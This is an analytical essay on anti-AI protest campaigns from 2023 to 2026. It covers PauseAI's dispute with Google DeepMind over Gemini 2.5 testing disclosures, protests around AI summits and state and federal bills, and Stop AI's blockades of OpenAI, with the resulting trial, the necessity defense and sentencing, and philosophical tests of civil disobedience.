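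On April 28 Google added 17 pages of test results and a reference to unnamed "third-party external testers". In a longer technical report that summer, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the model had solved six of 12 hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional and had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The model had not reached the level Google considered critical, but Google thought a revised version might do so within months. People had been using the model for weeks before Google published any findings of this kind.

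The technical report also said that Google had paid independent groups to test a version labeled "Preview 05-06", which appears to date from May 6, six weeks after the public release. The groups did not test the final version. This supports PauseAI's complaint that the public got the model before outsiders had finished checking it, though some outsiders may have seen the model earlier, since Google had referred to external testers in April.

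### The mock trial

PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) called it the group's biggest protest yet. PauseAI had predicted that more than 100 people would attend, but Loubser's newspaper report gives no count. One protester, Louis Bergman, flew in from Philadelphia.

The group asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would rule out the excuse that a model was "experimental". It also asked Google to publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models and, for each release, to name the government agencies and independent groups that had tested the model and say when they had done so.

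The protesters talked about much more than the Seoul promise. Bergman, who lobbies the US Congress, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, warned that everyone would die if anyone built the technology. Ella Hughes, the organizer, spoke about law graduates in Germany who were struggling to find work. Loubser's article opened with the risk to human life and reached the Seoul promise only after several paragraphs, so coverage in the local press, at least, was broader than PauseAI's demand.

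Google DeepMind responded that it was committed to developing AI safely and would keep updating its testing and reporting, but it did not address the three requests.

### The letter from British parliamentarians

PauseAI UK repeated the requests on August 29, 2025, in an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 parliamentarians had signed it. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include the former defence secretary Des Browne, the Bishop of Oxford, the Conservative Desmond Swayne and the Green Siân Berry.

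The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and said it had failed to meet paragraph VIII. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it acknowledged that it had given the model to the institute only after releasing it to the public.

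The case that Google broke its promise is stronger under paragraph VIII than under paragraph I. Paragraph I let Google judge when outside evaluations were appropriate, and Google said it had tested the model before release. Even PauseAI accused it only of violating the spirit of that paragraph. Under paragraph VIII, Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, but it did not answer when reporters asked directly in April. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require a separate explanation for every model. Still, Google could have said in one sentence who had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people who wanted to know waited five months.

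The protest didn't prompt most of Google's disclosures. Reporters and policy experts had been pressing the company since early April, and it published the model card and the main test results before the protest in King's Cross. The letter probably helped bring out the testers' names, because Google gave them to TIME while the magazine was preparing its story about the letter. Google's reply included no timetable for future reports and no new definition of deployment.

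### From a pause to a broken promise

PauseAI told people considering joining the June protest that a moratorium on frontier AI remained its "ultimate goal". It conceded that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody would be able to hold them to account once the risks were existential.

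The narrower demand made it easier to find allies. The parliamentarians' letter cited estimates by leading researchers of a 10% or greater chance that AI could cause human extinction, but someone who doubted those estimates could still want Google to say who had tested its model. The demand was also harder for Google to dismiss, because the protesters were quoting the company's own commitments instead of asking it to accept their forecast.

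Google could have granted all three requests and still gone on training more powerful models just as quickly. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby in London, and that other companies appeared to have broken their promises too. For instance, xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation instead.

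## Protests timed to summits and legislative votes

If voluntary commitments don't work, as Miller concluded, protesters have reason to gather where governments make decisions rather than at company offices. At a summit or before a vote, reporters are already there, the officials inside have the power to act, and the deadline makes it harder for them to put the matter off. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* argues that only a summit can bring about a true pause, because countries are racing each other much as companies are. The group hoped for a treaty under which governments would halt development until they understood the risks better.

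All of this depends on the decision still being open when the protesters arrive. At the four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026, the decisions had mostly been made by then.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. PauseAI's original goal had been to get one government to hold such a meeting, and the group says Britain announced this one five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. By the group's own list of protests, the gap was under three weeks. Either way, the timing is weak evidence that the protest influenced the decision. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and they are more likely to have influenced him than a handful of protesters.

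PauseAI and its allies first called protests for October 21 in seven places across six countries. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, urged supporters to come in person because money and intellectual support could not replace a crowd. Protesters then went to Bletchley on the first day of the summit there. PauseAI (2023) demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI and a ban on building superintelligence, and asked companies to support a pause in principle. The group published no turnout figure.

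The protesters had little chance of meeting a delegate. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) described high metal fences, roadblocks, and police on foot, bicycles and horses. Kabir Kumar, a protester, feared that his eight-year-old sister would not reach adulthood and doubted that the summit would do enough to protect her.

Matt Clifford, who organized the summit for Sunak, had already called the pause the protesters wanted "premature" and did not expect "hard controls". PauseAI quoted both remarks in its press release, so it knew his position before the protest. That day, the governments published a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do serious, even catastrophic harm. AISI's *First AI Safety Summit*, an official British summary, records agreement on the importance of testing. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers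 and securo-pragmatists* argued that the meeting had moved the world forward on AI safety. That is a fair assessment of a first meeting, but the summit did not bring a pause any closer.

### Seoul, May 2024

On May 13, 2024, eight days before the second summit, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. In London, about 20 people gathered outside the government department responsible for AI, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). They wanted a freeze on new frontier models, which governments would lift only for companies that let evaluators test their models thoroughly. One protester, Tara Steele, had seen demand for freelance writing fall since ChatGPT came out, but said she came mainly because she feared what later models could do.

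Protesting at a ministry before the summit was better timed than protesting outside the summit while it met. Even so, the summit's best-known result, the companies' safety pledges, must have been nearly finished by then. *Seoul AI summit opens* (Kim and Chan, 2024) reported that the companies announced the pledges as the summit opened on May 21. Sixteen companies are unlikely to have drafted and approved a common text in the eight days after the protests.

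The Seoul pledges included a promise to abandon a model if a company could not control its most extreme risks. No other summit produced anything so close to a pause, though the pledges were voluntary. PauseAI later used them against Google DeepMind. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the spread of government AI safety institutes as another real result. It also noted that attendance and news coverage were down from Bletchley, which weakens the case for relying on a summit to bring reporters.

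### Paris, February 2025

PauseAI organized its next round of protests for February 7 to 11, 2025, around the two-day summit in Paris. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* advertised 17 protests in other cities. These were plans, so they don't show how many people came. According to PauseAI's *Next International Protest*, the common demand was for the summit to focus on safety. In London, PauseAI UK called for an "AI Pause Treaty".

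A draft of the summit's closing statement, leaked the week before, showed very little progress on safety, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Miller wanted Britain to lead on the subject, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend. The summit then moved further from what the protesters wanted. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, described a flurry of investment announcements and a shift toward deregulation in *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

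### New Delhi, February 2026

No AI safety protest of note took place at the fourth summit, which opened in New Delhi on February 16, 2026. In *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, PauseAI instead asked supporters to sign a petition and email the officials who shape their country's position. An online tool for the emails covered 13 countries, with Germany to follow. The group asked for mandatory independent tests before companies deploy the most powerful models, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries, but it did not ask for a pause.

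The protest that did make news was about trade, which the delegates had not come to discuss. NDTV (2026) reported that members of the Youth Congress, the youth wing of India's main opposition party, took off their shirts at the venue and shouted slogans against a trade agreement with the United States.

Before the summit, The Wire's *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) analyzed the event's 793 public sessions and concluded that the government and large technology companies controlled the agenda. Afterwards, Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) criticized each summit for favoring "soft governance instruments" and called on governments to adopt binding rules.

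About 150 people demonstrated on September 2, 2026, outside a forum of the G20, the group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to ABC11's *Protesters gather outside Carolina Inn during G20 forum* (2026). Students from a local Sunrise group and retired university staff blocked the street and talked about pension funds, jobs, housing and the environment. A Sunrise spokesperson said they had come to "make noise" and to show technology billionaires that they were paying attention, but these aims included no specific demand for the ministers.

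### State laws in California and New York

The campaigns for the main state AI safety laws involved hardly any street protest. A governor deciding whether to sign a bill should still be a better target than a summit, because one person has to say yes or no to a public text by a known date.

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30, 2024 to sign or veto it. On September 9, a plane circled the state Capitol for three hours, towing a banner that urged Newsom to sign (Economic Security California Action, *SB 1047 Takes Flight!*, 2024). More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office that month and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Wiener held an online press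 conference with women's and youth groups. Meta hosted events to rally startups against the bill, according to an article reposted by the National Organization for Women. No notable street rally took place, and Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Street protest seems to have played no part in that either. ABC7 News' *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (2025) covered both a Stop AI protest at OpenAI's offices and Wiener's whistleblower proposal, but no bill before the legislature would have imposed the permanent ban that Stop AI wanted.

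In December 2025, supporters of New York's RAISE Act made what The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) called a final push. It consisted of a letter in which more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, and a newspaper opinion piece. No notable street protest took place in the state. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, after getting legislators to rewrite it on the model of California's weaker law. The legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

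### Congress

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Opponents had gathered more than 25,000 petition signatures by June 4, according to Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) cited that margin when supporters of a moratorium tried to attach one to the annual defense bill that autumn. ABC7 News had linked the Stop AI protest in May to the first attempt, but a small rally outside a company in San Francisco can't explain the nearly unanimous Senate vote.

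The second attempt led to the protest that best fits the argument about timing. On December 2, 2025, the evening before a House hearing on child safety, parents whose children had died after online harms projected slogans onto the National Gallery of Art, a few blocks from the Capitol. *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025), from the minor news site BriefGlance, describes the scene. The parents objected to one provision that negotiators could still remove.

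Congress left it out of the final bill. But 36 state attorneys general and 280 state lawmakers had asked for the same thing, and key senators had threatened to block the whole bill, so the parents' contribution cannot be isolated. Their protest was about children's safety and did not mention extinction. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. Demand Progress, a campaign group, assembled a letter opposing it from unions and consumer organizations, and groups in Massachusetts sent Trahan another (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and a later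 revision left stronger state laws in place.

That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which had been many protesters' main demand since 2023 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders had spoken about AI legislation at a Washington conference eight days earlier. No notable street protest accompanied any of these federal proposals.

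On September 15, 2026, PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street in London. The same day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government called the bill the wrong approach. The timing may be a coincidence, since *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) linked the demonstration to a sudden rise in the group's support after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

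### Summits compared with company offices

A summit can make a small protest newsworthy. TIME would probably not have written about 20 people outside a British ministry in an ordinary week. But the technology press also covered small office protests, and PauseAI UK's complaint about DeepMind later reached TIME through the parliamentarians' letter, without a summit. Protesters at a summit also have to compete with heads of government and billionaires for coverage.

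Organizers have also drawn crowds without a summit. A week after the New Delhi meeting, a march on AI company offices in London drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's rally on November 21, 2026 drew around 1,000, and hundreds marched to Downing Street on December 5 with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, another British campaign (Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). No AI summit was under way on either date. The movement was much larger than in 2023, so these numbers can't be compared directly with those for Bletchley or Seoul.

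Google DeepMind can publish a safety report, but it cannot conclude a treaty. The governments at a summit could, which makes a summit the better target for that demand. In practice, though, no delegate arrived with a pause treaty to sign, and any major country could have refused to join one. A pending bill is a more realistic target, because a governor can sign it and a committee can delete a clause. Campaigners had several chances to influence such bills between 2024 and 2026, and mostly responded with letters, calls and petitions. Those may well be better ways to persuade a legislator, but a movement that says it protests because government action is needed might have been expected to protest as well.

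### Whether a protest on the day comes too late

Diplomats negotiate a summit's text over weeks or months, and leaders rarely reopen it because of a crowd outside. Clifford's remarks before Bletchley, the pledges ready at the opening in Seoul and the leaked draft in Paris all support this objection. The obvious remedy is to start earlier and press the officials who write each country's position. PauseAI partly did this with its emails before New Delhi, but sent them close to the meeting. According to Wikipedia's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, so protesters have more time to try this approach.

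Organizers can reply that they never expected to change the text on the day, and that a protest recruits members and influences what the next meeting discusses. PauseAI argued something similar before the New Delhi summit. It promised to publish the number of participants and, if the summit failed, to make clear that citizens had warned their governments.

The summits give little support to the claim about agendas. The first was called a safety summit, the third an action summit and the fourth an impact summit. PauseAI itself wrote that Paris had sidelined safety and that New Delhi might drop it.

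The case that the protests helped recruitment is somewhat better. Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown steadily from the two people at its first protest. But tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, after Coxon's warning and news of AI agents hacking companies. Three years of protests had given alarmed people an organization to join, but did not cause that surge.

Legislation offers a clearer example of a defeat that shaped the next decision. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener argued in a statement on a California State Senate website that the debate had advanced AI safety internationally and forced the major labs to specify the protections they could offer. SB 53 became law a year later, and New York then based the RAISE Act on it. Wiener's bill and the coalition behind it had kept the issue under debate, with a plane flown over Sacramento but no street protest.

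## The blockades of OpenAI and the criminal cases that followed

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Stop AI began blocking OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Stop AI's notice of the first trial date lists three blockades by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter: one of the road outside 1515 Third Street on September 12, and two of the entrance at 575 Florida Street on September 24 and October 21.

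Stop AI's members planned to get arrested. Before the October blockade, an organizer wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that they would return to the Florida Street gate after each release until a court held them in jail to await trial. They would then plead the necessity defense, which excuses breaking the law when doing so was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organizer thought that winning might leave them free to keep blocking AI offices and data centers.

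An acquittal would not have given them that freedom. A jury's verdict settles only one case and sets no precedent, so police could have arrested them for blocking the same gate the next morning, and prosecutors could have tried them for it before a new jury. OpenAI could also have sued them for its losses.

### The blockade of February 22, 2025

The blockade that led to a conviction took place on a Saturday afternoon. Stop AI had advertised a "legal protest" outside OpenAI's offices at 1455 Third Street, and its event page lists 75 attendees. The protest was about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of training its models on copyrighted work without permission. Stop AI claimed in the invitation that someone had killed Balaji, but San Francisco's medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide.

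Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors, and invited others to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity", put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, KQED reported. He then sat down in front of the door with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties who had spent about 40 years at City College of San Francisco.

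OpenAI called 911 and asked police to remove the protesters. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the summary of trial evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and police cited them. The blockade ended when the chain was cut.

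OpenAI's offices were closed that day, according to KQED. The three blockades in 2024 were all on weekdays, when they could delay people's work, so the only blockade known to have reached a jury was the one least likely to interrupt OpenAI. The officers' offer also gave prosecutors an answer to any claim that the protesters had no lawful way to make their point.

### From the arrests to the trial

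The charges were misdemeanors, which in California usually carry at most a year in county jail. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to be tried for the 2024 blockades on January 6, 2025, but Stop AI expected a delay. In November 2025 they were still awaiting trial, with Kaufmyn as a co-defendant. All three readily admitted to blocking OpenAI and wanted to use the trial to publicize their cause. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction from AI.

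The defense wanted Sam Altman to testify, and in November 2025 a member of its team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn said as the trial began that the defense hoped to reissue it, but Altman does not appear to have testified.

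Kirchner missed the November 21 hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over threats that authorities attributed to him.

Reichstadter was under a stay-away order, a court order that bars a defendant from a named place while a case is pending. On December 3 he announced he would keep protesting at OpenAI. The next evening, hours before the trial was due to start, police arrested him outside its headquarters for allegedly violating the order. The jail was holding him without bond the following day. An organizer was now in jail before trial, as anticipated in the 2024 plan, though not for returning to the Florida Street gate. The court moved the trial to January 29, 2026, but it did not begin then either.

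Kaufmyn was the only defendant when her trial finally opened. About 20 Stop AI members held a press conference at City Hall that morning, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to respond to the group's emailed invitation.

Kaufmyn's is also the only one of the three cases known to have reached a verdict by December 2026. Stop AI's members had still not seen Kirchner when her trial began, and no later report describes his arrest. Reichstadter was free by the start of the trial and spoke at the press conference. No press report describes a trial, plea or dismissal on his OpenAI charges, or how the court dealt with the alleged breach of its order. Police had detained several people at the February 2025 blockade, but KQED named no defendants besides these three.

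### Kaufmyn's conviction and sentence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on June 9, 2026 that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four counts:

- interfering with a business (Penal Code section 602.1(a))
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (section 602(k))
- unlawful assembly (section 407)
- refusing to disperse (section 409)

Jenkins's office described the last of these as refusing to disperse "at a riot", but the section also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning. Two people who meet to commit a trespass can be an unlawful assembly, even without violence. Jenkins said the jury had rejected the notion that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The jury could convict Kaufmyn of these offenses without finding that she had endangered anyone.

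Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues" (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Section 602.1 exempts activity that the state or federal constitution protects, which may explain the ruling. If Mishaan is right, Kaufmyn was sentenced on three counts, although some later news reports still listed the business charge.

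Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. California gives prisoners two days' credit for each day they spend in county jail, so she had to serve seven. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service.

The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which probably rules out the stretch of sidewalk where police had offered to let her protest. Mishaan planned to challenge the order.

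Kaufmyn entered jail on August 14, 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That is true of jail sentences after a conviction, but Reichstadter had been in the same county jail eight months earlier. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* included a recording from the jail in which Kaufmyn said that AI systems might eventually take control and kill everyone. She also blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings.

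### What California's necessity defense requires

The defense was made for emergencies like the one in *People v. Lovercamp* (1974). Two women had fled a California prison because, they said, other inmates were threatening to sexually assault them and the staff had done nothing about their complaints. A state appeals court ruled that the jury should have heard their defense. The danger they described was immediate and specific, and escaping got them away from it.

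California judges explain the defense to jurors with a standard instruction, CALCRIM 3403. A defendant must prove that all of the following are more likely true than not:

- The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
- There was no adequate legal alternative.
- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- The defendant actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
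- A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed so too.
- The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge can refuse to give the instruction if the evidence on any point is too weak for a reasonable jury to accept. Protesters often lose at this stage, so the jury never considers the question.

There was little doubt that Kaufmyn was sincere, and she had not helped create the danger she feared. A chain on an office door could trap people in a fire, but the building was closed and the protesters were sitting outside in front of police, and any real chance of human extinction would outweigh that risk. But the instruction refers to a danger "avoided", and it is hard to say what danger the chain avoided.

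#### Whether there was an emergency

California courts look for a threat in the immediate future. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Even by her own estimate, the risk was no more urgent on February 22 than the day before or the week after.

The defendants' best reply is that people must act while action can still work, and that this chance may pass long before anyone dies. Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed toward a cliff whose edge nobody can see. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it stretches the idea of an emergency so far that someone could use it at any time to justify breaking the law over a distant catastrophe.

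Stop AI's organizer recognized this difficulty in 2024 and planned for the defendants to testify about "imminent harms (not just extinction risk)". The post accused OpenAI of generating disinformation and deepfakes. Such harms were already happening, which makes it easier to argue that they were imminent. But they are less grave than extinction, and people can sue over them or complain to regulators.

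#### Whether there were legal alternatives

The protesters could have moved to the sidewalk or, over a longer period, lobbied, petitioned or campaigned for legislation. They might answer that none of this had stopped OpenAI, and that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 five months before the blockade showed how poorly lawful methods worked. Courts, however, generally distinguish between having no lawful option and having one that failed. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to the city's supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", which supports the argument that the protesters had a legal alternative.

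#### Whether the blockade could prevent the harm

The defense called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness. Russell has long warned about uncontrolled AI development. Kaufmyn also cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Such evidence can show that fear of AI is reasonable, and Altman's testimony might have added to that evidence.

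But under the instruction, the test is whether a reasonable person would think that the act itself was necessary to prevent the harm. Locking the front door of an empty office for an afternoon did not stop OpenAI from training a model, and neither Russell nor Altman could have changed that. When Reichstadter described what the blockades had achieved, he said they had "gotten attention around the world". Attention might lead to a law or a change of mind at OpenAI, but the blockades would then have worked by persuading other people to prevent the harm, as a lawful rally would.

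The defense was weakest on this point. A series of blockades that actually kept engineers from their computers would fit the instruction somewhat better, but would also do more damage and risk heavier charges.

### The federal rule on indirect protest

Federal courts on the West Coast no longer let most protesters use the necessity defense. In 1989 about 30 people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest US spending in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and ignored orders to leave. Three of those convicted appealed because the trial judge had not let them argue necessity. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *United States v. Schoon* (1991).

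The court distinguished between direct and indirect civil disobedience. In direct civil disobedience, people break the law they object to or stop officials from carrying it out, as a Black customer did by sitting at a segregated lunch counter. The court called the Tucson protest indirect because the protesters did not object to the rules against obstructing a tax office, but broke them to protest a policy made elsewhere.

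It held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, for three reasons. A policy that Congress lawfully adopted is not a legal harm. The protest cannot end the policy by itself, because someone else has to decide to change it. And protesters always have a lawful alternative, since they can ask Congress to act.

Kaufmyn also did not object to the law of trespass, so her protest looks indirect in this sense. It helps her that no legislature had voted for OpenAI to build artificial general intelligence, whereas the Tucson protesters opposed a decision by elected representatives. Blocking the company that does the work is also closer to the supposed harm than disrupting a tax office. The court's other two reasons still apply, because OpenAI or a government would have had to decide to stop the work, and Kaufmyn could have lobbied for a law.

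*Schoon* does not bind California's courts. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the defense for federal crimes, but Kaufmyn faced state charges, and California's appeals courts set the rules for those. CALCRIM 3403 does not rule out the defense for indirect protest. A California judge may find the federal reasoning persuasive, but must still decide whether the evidence could satisfy the state's test.

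### Whether Kaufmyn's jury considered necessity

Kaufmyn said at the start of her trial that Mishaan would argue necessity, but Judge Begert had not yet ruled on whether to allow that defense. She expected the trial to last about ten days if he allowed it and less if he did not.

The jury appears to have heard at least part of the argument. Russell testified, and an AI expert's evidence would have had little bearing on whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a locked door. The Israeli news site ynet also reported in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. That account is consistent with Kaufmyn's surprise that the jurors convicted her after hearing Russell.

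None of this establishes that Begert gave the jurors the necessity instruction. A judge can let an expert testify and then, after hearing all the evidence, decide that it falls short on one of the required points. The jurors would then have heard about the danger of AI without being allowed to acquit because of it. The District Attorney's announcement did not mention necessity. The jurors probably heard the necessity argument, but no published account shows whether they were legally allowed to acquit on that basis.

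The jurors ruled on Stop AI's case only if Begert gave the instruction. If he did, they rejected it as a legal excuse, possibly only because of the sidewalk or the closed office. Either way, they did not decide whether AI threatens humanity or whether the blockade was morally justified.

### How the sentence compares

On August 21, 2026, about when Kaufmyn's seven days were due to end, another San Francisco judge sentenced seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge. They had stopped traffic for four hours with cars and locked arms on April 15, 2024, to protest Israel's war in Gaza. Mission Local (2026) reported that each got 30 days in jail, 15 of which could be spent in a work program, along with six months' probation and more than $1,000 in fines. The local news site Richmondside reported that they would probably serve no more than 15 days in jail, with credit for four days in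 custody before trial.

The Golden Gate Bridge protesters affected other people far more than Kaufmyn did. A jury convicted them of false imprisonment as well as unlawful assembly and obstructing a road, according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026). Yet their 30-day jail terms were only about twice as long as her 14 days. Her sentence was nearly 4 percent of the one-year maximum she faced, while theirs were less than 2 percent of a possible five years. Those percentages are a poor measure of severity, because the maximum rises with every count that prosecutors add.

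Both judges gave light punishments compared with what the law allowed. In the bridge case, even the prosecutors had asked for only 16 days, a symbolic figure they reached by multiplying four hours by four counts of false imprisonment. Judge Teresa Caffese told the defendants that she was not sentencing them for their beliefs, but that people who practice civil disobedience "should be prepared to accept the consequences". Kaufmyn had said much the same about herself before her trial.

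The decision to prosecute can make a bigger difference than the sentence. Jenkins's office first charged 26 people over the Golden Gate Bridge blockade, and 19 of them had their charges dismissed or went through diversion, which lets a defendant avoid a conviction by meeting certain conditions. The seven who went to trial also faced a felony conspiracy charge, which prosecutors dropped at sentencing after the jury had deadlocked. After protesters blocked traffic on the Bay Bridge for hours in November 2023, prosecutors dropped the charges against 78 people, who instead did five hours of community service and paid restitution, according to ABC News' *San Francisco prosecutors charge 26 pro-Palestinian demonstrators who blocked Golden Gate Bridge*. Kaufmyn, who sat outside a closed office, was convicted and received a week in jail and up to 128 hours of service.

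British courts have been much harsher on some climate protesters. In May 2025 Ella Ward, a supporter of the campaign group Just Stop Oil, received 18 months in prison for planning to disrupt Manchester Airport, and others got up to 30 months, according to Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025). Ward had already spent ten months in jail awaiting sentence. The charge, conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, carries a maximum sentence of ten years. An airport shutdown would also have affected many more people than a locked office.

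Someone who chained the doors of Google DeepMind's London office would more likely be charged with "locking on", an offense Parliament created in the Public Order Act 2023. The offense covers attaching people or objects to each other, to a building or to land in a way that causes, or could cause, serious disruption to an organization. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. A defendant has a defense if they can prove a "reasonable excuse", and could also argue that a chain on a closed office could not have caused serious disruption.

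## Whether blocking an AI company's doors can be justified

Courts convicted many civil rights protesters whom most Americans now admire. Kaufmyn's conviction therefore does not settle whether she and the others were right to chain OpenAI's door on February 22, 2025. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether such acts are justified, and the blockade does much better on some than on others.

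### Four accounts of justified lawbreaking

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from the American philosopher's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, discusses protest in societies that are nearly just but still commit some serious wrongs. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls considers such an act justified if it opposes a substantial and clear injustice, if ordinary appeals have failed, and if it would not combine with other protests to cause serious disorder. He adds that protesters must consider harm to bystanders, and that even a justified protest can be unwise.

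In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963), Martin Luther King Jr. answered fellow clergymen who had called his campaign against segregation untimely. He described four steps: establish the facts, negotiate, prepare to endure blows and jail without retaliating, and only then take direct action. Direct action was meant to create enough tension to force a city that had refused to negotiate to do so. King thought people who break an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly" and accept the penalty. One of his tests for an unjust law was whether the people it burdened had been denied the vote.

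Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, puts more weight on conscience and conversation. Brownlee's *Reply to Critics* (2015) gives four conditions for a sincere moral conviction. People must act consistently, judge themselves and others by the same standards, not dodge the consequences, and try to discuss the matter with those who disagree. Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for the court cases of two Canadian climate protesters, sets three conditions for a justified protest. It must have a just cause, be a last resort, and be parsimonious, meaning no more severe than averting the threat requires and proportionate to it.

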